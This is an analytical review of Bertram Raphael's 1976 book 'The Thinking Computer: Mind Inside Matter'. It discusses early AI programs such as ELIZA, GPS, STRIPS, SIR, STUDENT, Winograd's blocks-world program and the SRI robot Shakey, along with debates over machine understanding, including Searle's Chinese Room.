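# Bertram Raphael's "The Thinking Computer: Mind Inside Matter" (1976)

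## What was the book, and did it argue that machines can think?

*The Thinking Computer: Mind Inside Matter* is an introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers, published by W. H. Freeman of San Francisco in 1976. Bertram Raphael, who wrote it, worked at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, and used the term artificial intelligence for "the study of how to make computers smarter." East Carolina University's library catalogue lists the book at 322 pages after the front matter and places it in a publisher's series in psychology. Open Library dates a paperback to February 1977, and a bookseller has listed a copy from a ninth printing, so Freeman kept the book in print for some time.

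This account rests on long extracts printed by two magazines. The September and October 1976 issues of *Computers and People* carried much of Chapter 6, on natural language. The other extract, Raphael's *The Thinking Computer* (1977), is an article in an anthology from the magazine *Creative Computing* and consists largely of material from the book. In Chapter 6 Raphael describes his subject as smarter and more useful computers, and the roles they will play over the next two decades. He expected computers to become almost as easy to access as typewriters or telephones, and to be used by "doctors, lawyers, school children, housewives." These were probably also the readers he hoped for. Edmund Berkeley, who edited *Computers and People*, assured his subscribers that the examples were "not too difficult."

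Raphael came to AI from physics and mathematics. For his doctorate at MIT, which he completed in 1964 under Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, he wrote SIR, a program that stored simple facts and answered questions about them. He joined SRI full-time in April 1965. There he helped invent A*, a method for finding the shortest route through a network of choices, and develop the mobile robot Shakey, a project he directed in 1970 and 1971. The book therefore covers some of his own work, and he is fairly critical of it. In Chapter 6, he reports that nobody could easily extend SIR, because each new kind of fact required new programs and changes to the old ones.

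Raphael was director of SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center in 1976, the year the book came out. The October 1976 issue of *Computers and People* includes a letter he signed as director, received on September 3 of that year. Short biographies omit this later period and give his years as director as 1970 to 1973. He spent 1973 and 1974 in Vienna as a Fulbright lecturer, so perhaps he gave up the post for that period and took it back afterwards.

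Outside the book, people mostly remember Raphael for a remark that appeared in print in 1971, which defines AI as the collective name for problems that "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer." The remark is secondhand; the British AI researcher Donald Michie attributed it to Raphael. Wikipedia's *AI effect* dates the remark itself to 1970. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, puts it first in a line of similar sayings, among them "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," which Douglas Hofstadter credited to Larry Tesler in 1979. O'Toole illustrates the pattern with symbolic mathematics. Programs that could factor polynomials and do calculus began as AI, worked well, and became a branch of algorithm design. Taken literally, the remark means that AI can never succeed at anything, since a problem leaves the field once someone solves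 it. Defining AI as "the study of how to make computers smarter" avoids this, because solved problems still count as the field's achievements.

### Two myths about computers

Raphael starts by saying that most people believe computers are inherently stupid and that talk of making them smarter is ridiculous. He blames two premises for this belief and calls them "misleading myths."

Raphael argues that a computer is a general-purpose machine for manipulating symbols, and he rejects the arithmetic myth that it is nothing but a big, fast arithmetic machine. He concedes that almost every computer has circuits for adding and subtracting, but he suggests looking in any computer's reference manual at the instruction set, the list of basic operations wired into the machine. Ten or perhaps twenty of these look like arithmetic, such as ADD, DIVIDE and FLOATING SUBTRACT. One or two hundred others do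 things like store, load, test, shift, skip, match or rewind a tape. He adds that a computer working on any kind of problem spends much of its time positioning, comparing, moving, choosing and copying.

The conclusion is right, but the count is weak support for it, because a machine's abilities depend little on how many kinds of instruction it has. A machine whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a new place in the program depending on the result can in principle carry out any computation that a machine with more instructions can. An opponent could also reply that MATCH and MOVE operate on patterns of ones and zeros, which are themselves numbers. Raphael's phrase "general-purpose" implies a better argument. A pattern in memory may stand for a number, a word, a chess piece or a doorway, and the machine handles them all in the same way. Addition is then just one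 of the things it can do to symbols. This refutes the idea that computers must deal only in quantities, but it leaves open whether any amount of symbol manipulation amounts to thought.

The second premise, the stupid-computer myth, is that computers are mere servants that can only carry out orders. Raphael considers this myth more persistent and more harmful than the other, and his first complaint is that it discourages people. Just as people won't try very hard to assemble a jigsaw puzzle if they are told the pieces can't fit together, researchers won't try very hard if they hear often enough that computers are stupid.

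He traces the idea to Ada Lovelace, who wrote about the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." Raphael dates this to 1842, but her notes came out in 1843. In the same notes, however, she anticipated Raphael's objection to the first myth by suggesting that the Engine might act on things other than numbers, and might even compose music.

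Raphael grants that Lovelace's claim is true "in a certain literal sense," because somebody must give the computer a program and, barring a broken circuit, it will do exactly what the program tells it to do. The task, he argues, is therefore to find instructions that will make the computer more intelligent. He asks whether a programmer could instruct a machine in learning, or in creating and inventing things, and answers, "Why not?" He bets that Lovelace would have been fascinated by the problem of ordering a computer to originate something.

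Part of this argument succeeds, since a machine can follow its instructions exactly and still produce results that nobody foresaw. The myth confuses two meanings of "told." A programmer can tell a machine an answer, or tell it how to find one that the programmer does not know. Only the first limits the machine to what its programmer already knows. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s adjusted its own way of scoring positions and came to play better than Samuel did, while following his instructions at every step. Raphael describes a smaller example in Chapter 6, a Harvard grammar program that found four meanings in a five-word sentence, some so odd that he suspects they delighted its designers. Alan Turing made a related reply in 1950 to what he called "Lady Lovelace's Objection," remarking that machines often took him by surprise.

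"Why not?" is a fair reply to anyone who says that obedience alone makes machine learning or invention impossible, but it gives no positive reason to expect success. The difficulty is in Lovelace's words "know how." There may be no procedure for invention, or people may never manage to write one down, or they may manage it only for checkers and algebra. Raphael's argument cannot show which of these is true, and he does not pretend that it can, since he calls the matter a research challenge. He also does not address who deserves the credit. If a program produces something new, someone may still insist that the programmer originated it. Samuel's case makes that claim harder to maintain but does not settle the question, because Samuel wrote the procedure by which the program improved.

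Raphael only partly argued that machines can think. He rejected two reasons for saying that they cannot, pointed to programs that solved problems, handled some English and interpreted pictures, and called the result a thinking computer. He did not define thinking in either extract, and he put the verb in quotation marks when he explained that a speech program has to take in a whole utterance and then "think" about it. Berkeley went further in his editorial for the September *Computers and People*, declaring that computers "can think and do think in many, many ways." Grabiner (1986) points out in *Computers and the Nature of Man* that the question goes back at least to Descartes in the seventeenth century. Raphael mostly avoided it, but he took a position on the narrower question of understanding.

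### A test of understanding

In Chapter 6 Raphael compares two programs that hold conversations. The first is ELIZA, written at MIT in 1966 by Joseph Weizenbaum, who later criticized uses of computers on moral grounds. ELIZA often sounds like a psychiatrist. It finds a key word or phrase in the user's input, swaps the pronouns, and fits the result into a stock reply. Raphael prints a session in which he asks for a good example for his book. When he mentions computers, it responds with a question about whether computers worry him. When he complains that his only problem is "to get you to carry on" a reasonable conversation, it returns his sentence with "to get I to carry on" in the middle. The slip shows that the program replaced "you" with "I" without regard to grammar. It also keeps no record of who is talking to whom or about what. "Actually it all works by syntactic trickery," Raphael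 writes, and he adds that a more careful interrogation would expose it.

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, built the second program, which simulates the conversation of an imaginary paranoid man. In the printed interview, the patient is Frank Smith, a twenty-eight-year-old post office worker. When asked why he is in the hospital, he answers that he should not be there. He says that the police brought him, that they arrest the wrong people, and that the law should go after the Italian crooks. Later he says that the Mafia is spying on him because he has evidence against it, and at the end he suspects that the interviewer does not believe him. Raphael admits that this looks something like what ELIZA could produce, but he holds that Colby's program "really does 'understand' what is going on," in the sense that an expert could look inside it and find representations of beliefs, fears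 and anxieties suited to each point in the conversation.

This criterion departs from the usual test of behavior. In Turing's imitation game, all that matters is whether a judge can tell the machine's typed answers from a person's. Raphael's own definition of a question-answering system is nearly as behavioral, since such a program shows that it understands by answering questions. Even when arguing against ELIZA, he appeals to what further questioning would reveal. With Colby's program, the evidence is internal. Two programs may produce similar transcripts, but only one understands, because something in it stands for the fear of the Mafia, changes as the conversation goes on, and helps determine the next reply.

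For an engineer that is a real difference, with consequences one can check. A program that keeps a record of what its character believes can stay consistent over a long conversation, while one that only rearranges the last sentence will eventually contradict itself. But the test depends heavily on the expert. If a programmer names a number in memory FEAR, the program runs just as it would if the label were X17. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, complained in 1976 about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and were then impressed by them. To apply Raphael's test honestly, the expert would have to ignore the labels and work out, from what raises the number and what it then affects, whether it plays the part of fear. In Colby's program, the number does only a little of what fear does. It changes what "Frank Smith" types, but it has no connection with a racing heart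 or any actual gangster. Raphael says that the program's vocabulary and its grasp of sentence structure still need considerable strengthening.

The philosopher John Searle raised a deeper objection in 1980, four years after the book. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. The person receives slips of paper with Chinese writing on them, matches the shapes against the rule book, copies out the shapes it specifies in reply, and passes them back. The rules are so good that Chinese readers outside think a native speaker wrote the replies. The person still understands no Chinese, despite doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, which is to manipulate symbols according to their shapes. Searle concluded that running a program can never by itself be enough for understanding. In a review for The New York Review of Books, he described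 his target as the theory that minds "just are computer programs of certain kinds."

Searle's argument applies directly to Raphael's test. The person in the room could run Colby's program by hand, in Chinese, keeping a ledger in which one entry goes up whenever certain characters arrive. An expert who read the ledger would find a representation of fear appropriate to that point in the conversation. The person keeping it would not be afraid and would not know that the conversation was about the Mafia. Raphael's condition would be met, even though nobody in the room would understand the conversation. Searle's main examples in 1980 were the story-understanding programs of Roger Schank, who had developed the method of representing meaning that Raphael says Colby's program used. Searle said his argument also covered ELIZA, so the contrast that mattered so much to Raphael made no difference to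 Searle.

The best reply is what Searle called the systems reply. The person in the room is only a component, like the processor in a computer. The whole arrangement of person, rules and ledger might understand Chinese, and it is no more surprising that the person doesn't than that a single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rules and the ledger and work outdoors. The person would then be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that one brain could be running two sets of processes, and that only one of them produces the person's report, "I don't understand Chinese." Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, whose collection Searle was reviewing, also thought that the picture of a man with slips of paper is misleading, because a rule book good enough to pass for a Chinese speaker would be unimaginably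 large and intricate.

The systems reply blocks Searle's inference, because the system could understand even if the person does not. But it gives no reason to think the system does understand, and it would take a strong argument to show that a program as small as Colby's does. Raphael's claim does not depend on this point, because he put "understand" in quotation marks and explained what he meant by it. Searle's argument does not affect the difference between the two programs in that sense. A claim that Colby's program understands as a person does would be harder to defend.

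Raphael had noticed a version of the problem himself. In the September extract, he discusses linguists who explain the meaning of a sentence by a "deep structure" beneath it. One might object, he writes, that this only puts off the question of how anything comes to mean something. He compares it to explaining intelligence by a homunculus, a little man inside the head who makes all the intelligent decisions. The same objection applies to beliefs and fears that an expert finds inside a program, although Raphael does not make the connection. He answers that "things are not really all that bad," because researchers now agree that meaning is the key to language, sentences do have a structure that any account must analyze, and there are several proposals for representing meaning. These are good reasons to continue the research, but they don't answer the objection.

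### "Mind Inside Matter"

Neither extract explains the subtitle. Raphael comes closest near the end of the anthology article, Creative Computing's *The Thinking Computer* (1977), where he lists what intelligent computers can do for society. In psychology, he writes, "computer models of mental behavior provide knowledge of how the mind works." This fits a book in a psychology series, and it supports a fairly modest reading of the subtitle, that a physical machine can carry out some of the processes people call mental, and that researchers learn about minds in general by building such machines. It does not support the reading that a computer is conscious, or that it has a mind in every sense that a person does. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) ask "How can a physical object have a mind?" in *Shakey*, a history of the robot. Two of the four, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson, had worked with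 Raphael at SRI. The question is close to his subtitle, but they asked it forty years later, so it is poor evidence of what he meant in 1976.

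## How did it explain problem solving and language?

To argue against the myth that computers are stupid, Raphael needed examples of programs that did something clever, and most of those he chose either solve problems or answer questions in English. He introduces problem solving with the example of Mr. Pollack, who is driving to a ski resort when he runs into a snowstorm and has to put on tire chains, perhaps for the first time. Mr. Pollack must work out which wheels they go on, which side faces up, whether to jack up the car or drive onto the chains, and how the linking mechanism works. Raphael asks whether anyone would do this by turning the facts into axioms and proving theorems, and answers, "Not likely!" He is intrigued that people manage with informal methods that also work on unfamiliar tasks, whereas most methods that scientists develop fit one technical kind of problem, such as a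 certain class of differential equations.

### Tire chains in a snowstorm

In AI, an operator is an action that changes one situation into another, and search means finding a sequence of operators that leads from the starting situation to the goal. The simplest kind of search starts with the actions possible now. In Raphael's example, once Mr. Pollack has stopped his car, he can wait for the snow to melt, drive on without chains, turn back, or get out. If he gets out, he can climb back in, jump up and down for warmth, or open the trunk. With the trunk open, he can unload the chains, jack and suitcases, or crawl in. Raphael follows the most direct path through these choices, which ends with Mr. Pollack lying in the slush, his fingers between a freezing axle housing and a hot exhaust pipe, trying to understand the chain links.

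The silly options are included because a program that simply lists the possible actions has no basis for excluding them, whereas a person would never consider crawling into the trunk. The number of sequences also grows very quickly. With four choices at each step, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible ten-step plans.

The General Problem Solver (GPS), a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, uses means-ends analysis instead. It chooses an operator that reduces an important difference between the present situation and the goal. For Mr. Pollack, the key difference is that the chains are not linked onto the wheels, so GPS first selects closing the links, even though that step belongs near the end of the plan. That leaves two smaller tasks: reaching a situation in which he can close the links, and getting from there to the finished job. So Mr. Pollack studies the linking mechanism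 while sitting in the warm car, then works out how to wrap the chain around the wheel, and goes on to less and less crucial matters.

The split reduces the number of sequences the program has to search. If closing the links is the sixth of the ten steps, the program has to find five steps before it and four after it, which gives 4^5 + 4^4, or 1,280 sequences, instead of more than a million. This reduction depends on picking the right operator and on the two halves not interfering with each other.

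Raphael's story is slightly unfair to plain search. A computer using plain search could also work out the whole plan in memory while Mr. Pollack stayed dry. He ends up in the slush because he acts before he has finished planning, which is a different mistake from planning in the wrong order. The better plan also has a gap, because he can't experiment with the chains in the car until he has fetched them from the trunk.

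More importantly, GPS depended on its user to specify that the links matter most. Mr. Pollack can guess this because he has dealt with buckles and clasps all his life. Raphael says that users got very little guidance on how to represent a problem, and that success depended heavily on the objects, operators and differences they invented. So when GPS solved a problem neatly, some of the intelligence may have been the user's.

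STRIPS, which scientists at SRI developed around 1969 to control an experimental robot, took over part of that work. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) describe the program in *STRIPS*, a paper that Raphael recommended to the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The program represents a situation as a collection of statements in formal logic. Each operator has conditions for its use and lists of the statements it makes false and those it makes true. Closing the links, for example, would require the statement that the chain is around the wheel, remove the statement that the links are open, and add the statement that they are closed. A theorem prover tries to prove the goal from the current statements. If it fails, the unfinished proof shows what is missing. STRIPS treats this as the difference and looks for an operator that would help complete the proof.

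The user therefore no longer had to invent the differences, but still had to write the statements and operators for each problem. Raphael claims only that STRIPS specified the form they must take. His "Not likely!" also needs some qualification, because theorem proving had returned as a part of informal problem solving. Its role was smaller than in an earlier planner for the same robot, which had tried to do all its planning by proof.

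Raphael compares GPS with "more formal search algorithms," which choose their operators in order from first to last. He had helped invent A*, the best known of these algorithms. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) gave its rule, which is to always extend the path with the smallest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. On a road map, the estimate can be the airline distance to the destination, since no road is shorter. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* will find a lowest-cost path whenever a path exists. GPS offers no such guarantee, but A* requires a numerical estimate of the remaining distance, which is hard to define for a problem like that of the man holding a chain in a snowstorm.

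### Why grammar was not enough

In the part of Chapter 6 that *Computers and People* printed in September 1976, Raphael conceded that FORTRAN and other artificial languages seemed better suited to computers than English, because their designers could change them at will and nobody fully understood the rules of a natural language. He still wanted computers to handle English, because he thought many of the people he expected to use them would never take full advantage of the machines if they had to learn programming first.

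In the 1950s, researchers tried to translate by computer with large dictionaries and elaborate grammars, hoping that correct word order, cases and tenses would preserve the meaning. Raphael says that these experiments "failed miserably." As an example, he reports that a computer translated the biblical sentence about the willing spirit and the weak flesh into Russian and back, and produced "The wine is agreeable but the meat has spoiled." Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, tells the same story with strong vodka and rotten meat, and remarks that everyone has heard it. Since their versions differ, the story was probably a joke that went around the field rather than a real result.

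Terry Winograd cites better evidence, a 1966 report by a National Academy of Sciences committee that judged the translation research a failure. He shows why with two sentences, one about a message delivered "by the next visitor" and the other about a message delivered "by the next day." The grammar looks the same, but a translator working into a language with no equivalent of the English passive has to know that only the visitor could have delivered the message.

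Raphael illustrates the difficulty of writing grammar rules with a toy phrase-structure grammar, a set of rules for replacing one symbol with a string of others until only words are left. His grammar produces "John gave the carrot to Mary," but it also accepts "Carrot gave the Mary to carrot." Researchers can add rules to exclude the nonsense, but new rules interact with old ones and give sensible sentences extra readings. A Harvard program with many thousands of rules found four readings of "Time flies like an arrow": time moves as an arrow does; an order to measure the speed of flies as one would measure an arrow's; an order to measure the speed of those flies that resemble an arrow; and a statement that insects called time-flies are fond of an arrow.

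This example is probably the best piece of teaching in the chapter. Most readers see one meaning and have to work to find the other three. They can tell from this that they use what they know about time and flies while they read, rather than listing every grammatical possibility and then choosing one.

Raphael is less sure how to give a program that kind of knowledge. One method labels each word with categories, so that "eat" may apply only to something Edible. But someone has to arrange the categories, and he finds no obvious order. Human could divide first into male and female, adult and child, or healthy and sick, and each choice simplifies some rules and complicates others. Case grammar, which many linguists preferred, lists the participants that an action requires. Giving needs a giver, a receiver and a gift, and also a time and place, even if the sentence mentions neither. Raphael says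 it was still an open question whether a computer could extract all this from English text.

### Baseball and algebra

In the October part, published in *Computers and People* (1976), Raphael turns to working programs and describes what an ideal question-answering system should do. It should accept facts and questions, and respond, in natural English. It should store at least thousands of facts and use them efficiently. It should work out the logical consequences of those facts when a question requires it, and it should converse without frustrating delays. Raphael says that no system could do all four, although various systems had achieved a good deal in each area separately.

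Understanding language in general was too hard, so researchers began with restricted domains. Raphael presents this as ordinary scientific practice, in which people solve a simpler version first and use the solution as a guide to the larger problem. Researchers could limit the vocabulary and the kinds of sentence, but he finds it more natural to limit the subject. People discussing one narrow subject tend to use only certain words and expressions, so limiting the subject also limits the language.

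BASEBALL, a program that researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built in 1960, stored the date, place, teams and score of every American League game in one season. It could answer "Whom did the Red Sox lose to on July 5?" and harder questions, such as whether every team had played in every park in every month. The narrow subject allowed shortcuts. For example, "score" is usually a noun in baseball, so the program treated it as a verb only when the sentence contained no other verb.

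Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, written at MIT in 1964, solved algebra problems stated in English. One of Raphael's examples is a puzzle about two ages. Mary is 24, which is twice Ann's age at the time when Mary was as old as Ann is now. How old is Ann? STUDENT first rewrites this in a stiffer form. Mary's age is 2 times Ann's age k years ago, and k years ago Mary's age was Ann's age now. If M stands for Mary's age now and A for Ann's, the sentences become three equations:

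M = 2(A − k)

M − k = A

M = 24

Raphael leaves the rest to the reader. The second equation gives k = 24 − A. Substituting that into the first gives 24 = 2(2A − 24), so A = 18 and k = 6. Six years ago Mary was 18, which is Ann's age now, and Ann was 12, which is half of Mary's age now.

The puzzle teaches well because its English is confusing but its algebra is easy. Almost all the difficulty is in translating one into the other, and a reader can follow how STUDENT does it. The program searched for words and phrases that it could replace with numbers, variables or operations such as "times," rather than analyzing sentences as a linguist would. In another of Raphael's problems, Tom gets twice as many customers as the square of 20 percent of his 45 advertisements, which comes to 162. STUDENT can solve this without any information about what a customer is, because it treats "the number of customers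 Tom gets" simply as the name of an unknown.

In *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, Bobrow (1964) explains that he chose algebra because equations were already a good way to store what such a problem says, and there were known procedures for solving them. Few other subjects offer both. Raphael admits that builders tailor restricted-domain systems so closely to one task that the systems are hard to generalize or transfer. This weakens his reason for starting with them. They mostly provided experience for people who wanted to build another special-purpose system.

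### How SIR counted John's fingers

For general knowledge, Raphael first discusses the semantic memory that Ross Quillian developed at Carnegie-Mellon in 1965. It was a kind of dictionary in which labeled links joined words directly to other words. When Quillian asked it to compare "plant" with "live," it found one path through the fact that a plant is a live structure and another through the food that a being needs to keep alive. Raphael says that nobody put the system to further use. That is a fair description of the program, but it understates the idea's influence, since psychologists soon tested similar networks as models of human memory.

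SIR, Raphael's own program, reasoned from its facts. *SIR* (Raphael, 1964) describes an internal model built from associations between words. The program filled this model by matching each sentence against a set of formats. The sample conversation begins with the facts that every boy is a person and that a finger is part of a hand. SIR rejects "Each person has two hands" as ambiguous because "has" can mean "owns" or "has as parts," so the user types that there are two hands on each person. When the user then asks how many fingers John has, SIR replies that it doesn't know whether a finger is part of John.

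The user adds that John is a boy and asks again. SIR can now connect John to fingers, because a boy is a person, a person has hands as parts, and a hand has fingers as parts. It lacks only the number of fingers per hand, so it prompts the user for it. The user types that every hand has five, repeats the question, and gets the answer 10, from two hands times five fingers.

The conversation shows what it means to work out a consequence, since nobody had told SIR how many fingers John has. The program also contained nothing specific to boys or hands. Its deductive routines dealt only with relations such as inclusion, part-whole, ownership and position, so they would have worked just as well with wheels and spokes.

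Those relations also made SIR hard to extend, as Raphael admits. Answering the question about fingers required combining inclusion, part-whole and number. With five relations, there are ten pairs that may interact, and with twenty there are 190. Raphael had seen this difficulty early. According to the thesis record for *SIR*, he proposed a more general successor, with its own formal logic, that would be simpler and more powerful.

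Raphael's four requirements do not include ease of extension, although his own program failed because it was hard to extend. Bobrow had included ease of extension in 1964 among his criteria for judging question-answering systems. A system could meet all of Raphael's requirements for one body of facts and still have to be rebuilt for another.

### Why Winograd's program impressed him

Raphael gave his warmest praise to the program that Winograd completed at MIT in 1971. It conversed about a simulated robot arm that moved toy blocks on a table. The user could tell it to pick up a block bigger than the one it was holding and put it in the box. To carry out this command, the program had to identify what the arm was holding, compare sizes, work out what "it" referred to, and free the hand before picking up anything else. Raphael was especially impressed that it could keep up a long conversation,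 interpret pronouns correctly, and handle sentence fragments. He judged its English adequate for practical use in any restricted domain.

He gives two reasons for its success, and the first is that grammar, meaning, problem solving and observation of the scene worked closely together. Grammatically, the order "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean either that the pyramid on the block should go into the box or that the pyramid should go onto the block in the box. A program that can check the table while analyzing the sentence can look for a blue pyramid on a block and drop the first reading at once if there isn't one. The Harvard grammar had no scene to check, so it could only list the possible readings.

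His other reason is that Winograd stored knowledge as procedures. Each word in the dictionary had a small program that checked whether the sentence used the word correctly. Other programs handled grammatical structures, and each action the robot could take had a program that worked out its effects. Winograd wrote that each piece of knowledge could call on any other in the system.

This could easily have brought back SIR's problem, since SIR also kept much of its knowledge in interdependent programs. Raphael thought that PLANNER, a new programming language from MIT, avoided it because programmers could add a procedure without worrying about every way it might interact with the others. In PLANNER, a procedure specifies a goal, and any procedure declared as able to achieve that goal may run, so a programmer can add one without editing the rest. This is an improvement, but it doesn't ensure that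 a hundred separately written procedures will give sensible results together.

Winograd was more confident than Raphael that his language programs could work beyond the table of blocks. He wrote that they did not depend on any special subject and that people had already adapted them to other uses. Five years later, Raphael reported only that several laboratories were trying to extend the system, without predicting whether they would succeed. Raphael's account passes over one way the blocks made the task easier. The program had a complete and accurate description of its world, so it could check the facts whenever a sentence was unclear. Winograd's preface has a harder example, in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. To decide who "they" are, a reader has to know something about councilmen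 and revolutionaries, and a list of objects would not provide that knowledge.

### What the everyday examples hide

Raphael's examples work because his readers already know how many fingers John has and which meaning of "Time flies" is right, so they can see what the program lacks. For a general reader, this is better than a page of notation. Raphael is also honest about the programs' limits, often describing what a program could not do right after explaining what it did.

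But readers also know which facts matter, so choosing them seems effortless. When SIR answered "10," it had accepted five facts from its user and used all five, so it had no irrelevant facts to ignore. Raphael wanted a system with thousands of facts, and there are about 26 quadrillion ways to choose five facts from 5,000. A sensible program would try only some of these combinations, and deciding which to try is most of the problem. SIR didn't face that problem in the conversation about John's fingers. A larger store of facts also gives a program more to reason with but makes it harder to reason without frustrating delays, so three of Raphael's requirements conflict.

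Raphael lists larger data bases among the current directions in problem-solving research, since they would give programs the general knowledge they need. He treats this knowledge mainly as something still to be supplied. Mr. Pollack's snowstorm suggests that it would also make problem solving harder, because each action added to a program's knowledge is another option it might consider when it stops the car.

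## How did it explain speech, vision and robots, and were its forecasts right?

Extra knowledge can slow down a planner like Mr. Pollack, but it mostly speeds up listening and seeing, because someone who knows what is likely to come next has fewer possibilities to choose between. Raphael uses this idea to explain why computers had done so badly at recognizing speech and objects, and how they might do better.

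### The watermelon box

In the October 1976 extract in *Computers and People*, Raphael describes a "watermelon box" that an acoustics engineer had built more than twenty years earlier. It had a microphone in front and a red light on top that flashed whenever anyone nearby said "watermelon." The box detected four distinct, evenly spaced vowel sounds, which Raphael writes as a, e, e and o. "Watermelon" seemed to him the only English word with those sounds in that order.

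People use only about 10,000 words in conversation, so Raphael asks whether 10,000 boxes would make a complete speech-recognition system. He says no, because few other words are so easy to test for. He doesn't mention two other difficulties. Boxes for "water" and "melon" would also flash at "watermelon", and something would have to choose among them. And even if each box flashed wrongly only once in every 10,000 words, the whole set would average one false flash for every word spoken.

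For about twenty years, researchers built bigger versions of the box anyway. William Dersch's Shoebox, which IBM showed to reporters in 1961, also relied on voiced sounds like "a" and "o," according to IBM's *Speech recognition*. Science News reported in 1967 that a later IBM device could recognize the words one through nine. Raphael says the best of these systems could recognize about 100 words, and only when they were spoken carefully, one at a time, by someone whose voice the system was tuned to.

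Raphael points out that people are not very good at recognizing isolated words by sound either. Telephone operators learned to say "n-eye-un" because callers confuse "nine" with "five" on a bad line, and the other digits don't help tell them apart. At a noisy party, people can follow a conversation despite missing many words, but they struggle to catch a stranger's name. Raphael concludes that recognizing many isolated words purely by sound is probably harder than following the gist of a conversation.

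The speech programs of the 1970s therefore took in a whole utterance before trying to interpret it. They looked for the clearest part, used the topic and grammar to predict the words around it, and checked those predictions against the sound. This let them work in either direction from a fairly certain word, without first listing every phrase the sounds might represent.

### The chess program that preferred its own move

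Raphael's best example of this method is a case where it failed. Researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University built a system that let a person play chess against a computer by speaking the moves. When the player said "Pawn to queen four," the computer recorded "Pawn to king four." It could not distinguish "queen" from "king" very well, so it used the position on the board to choose between them, and it rated the king move higher.

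Later speech systems combined sound and expectation with a rule from probability theory:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The left side, the probability of the words given the sound, is proportional to how well the sound fits the words multiplied by how likely the words were before anyone spoke. Suppose "queen" scores 0.6 for its fit with the sound and "king" scores 0.4, but the program had assigned a probability of 0.8 to the king move and 0.2 to the queen move. Then "queen" gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and "king" gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the program chooses "king" even though "queen" fits the sound better.

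Raphael says that the program "went a bit too far" in relying on context. It also used the wrong kind of context, favoring the best move rather than the move this player was likely to make. If its data had shown the player opening with the queen's pawn in seven games out of ten, "queen" would have won by 0.42 to 0.12. So a speech program needs to account for what the speaker wants, even when the speaker is mistaken.

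### Wrapped presents and toy blocks

Raphael uses wrapped presents to show that vision depends on prior knowledge. A child who sees a handlebar sticking out of a large, shapeless wrapping recognizes the bicycle he was expecting. A small flat box from Aunt Agnes at Christmas probably contains another tie, while one at a bar mitzvah probably contains another pen-and-pencil set. If people can't guess, they read the tag, feel the weight, or shake the box. Raphael concludes that it is unfair to expect a computer to recognize objects unless it knows something about their usual size, shape, color and relation to other things.

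Raphael argues that many vision researchers may have made recognition harder by removing context. They had tried to simplify the task by pointing their cameras at boxes and wedges, which have straight edges and neat mathematical descriptions. But toy blocks come in almost any size, can sit almost anywhere, and rarely have surroundings that help to identify them.

This is true of blocks in general, but it depends on what the program knows about them. In a lecture, *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, Raphael (1972) described the opposite case, in which a scene must contain either a rectangular object or a triangular one, and a program need only look for pairs of parallel lines. Recognition is very easy here because there are few possibilities. The program also doesn't have to deal with shadows, textures or curved surfaces. So simplifying the objects can help a great deal, as long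 as the program still has some idea of what to expect.

SRI's robot relied on facts about its surroundings and on specially prepared rooms. Charles Rosen, who inspired the project, explained that a dark rectangle on a wall could be a doorway if it had the right dimensions and met the known line of the floor. In *An Experimental Mobile Automaton* (1970), he thought that machine perception needed many such facts that the camera could not provide. The researchers painted the blocks so that their edges would show up on a low-resolution television camera, and used dark baseboards to mark where the walls met the floor.

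### Shakey and the ramp

Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels that carried a television camera, a range finder and wire feelers. A large computer elsewhere controlled it by radio. In Raphael's best-known example, someone types "PUSH THE BOX OFF THE PLATFORM." Shakey has no arm and can't reach the box from the floor, so it finds a ramp, pushes the ramp against the platform, rolls up, and pushes the box off. The Cyberneticzoo website's page about the robot, *1967*, dates photographs of this task to October 7, 1969.

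Before giving Shakey the command, the researchers had entered general rules about using a ramp to get from the floor to a platform. The program then had to work out that this ramp would help with this box, and put the steps in order. Rosen considered this a crude example of tool use, which seems fair, since the rules did not contain the plan.

Raphael also reported that the robot "quite often fails to do this task." Its wheels slipped, it misjudged where things were, or it pushed badly. The version completed in 1969 sent the steps of a plan to the motors one after another without checking whether each had worked. If every step succeeds nine times in ten, a ten-step plan succeeds about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). He admitted that a long, complicated plan had virtually no chance of succeeding.

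The planner also had trouble with things that should stay the same. Raphael's example is a robot at position A that has to close an open window at position B. The program can prove that the robot will get to B, but it can't assume that the window will still be open when the robot arrives. Someone has to add the rule

Open(x, s) → Open(x, go(y, z, s))

which means that if x is open in situation s, it is still open after the robot goes from y to z. People wouldn't think of mentioning this, but a program that works only by proof needs such a rule for every property that an action leaves alone. This is part of what AI researchers call the frame problem. STRIPS, the planner that replaced it, avoided these rules by listing only what each action changed.

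The version of Shakey that SRI finished at the end of 1971 could deal with some mistakes. A program called PLANEX stored the expected effect of each action and checked whether the action had achieved it before starting the next one. If Shakey ran into an unknown object, it could back up, add the object to its map and plan a way around it. The program also kept an estimate of the possible error in Shakey's recorded position and increased it with each movement. When the estimate became too large, Shakey looked at a nearby landmark, such as the corner of a room, and corrected the recorded position. The speech programs used much the same method when they predicted a word and then checked it against the sound.

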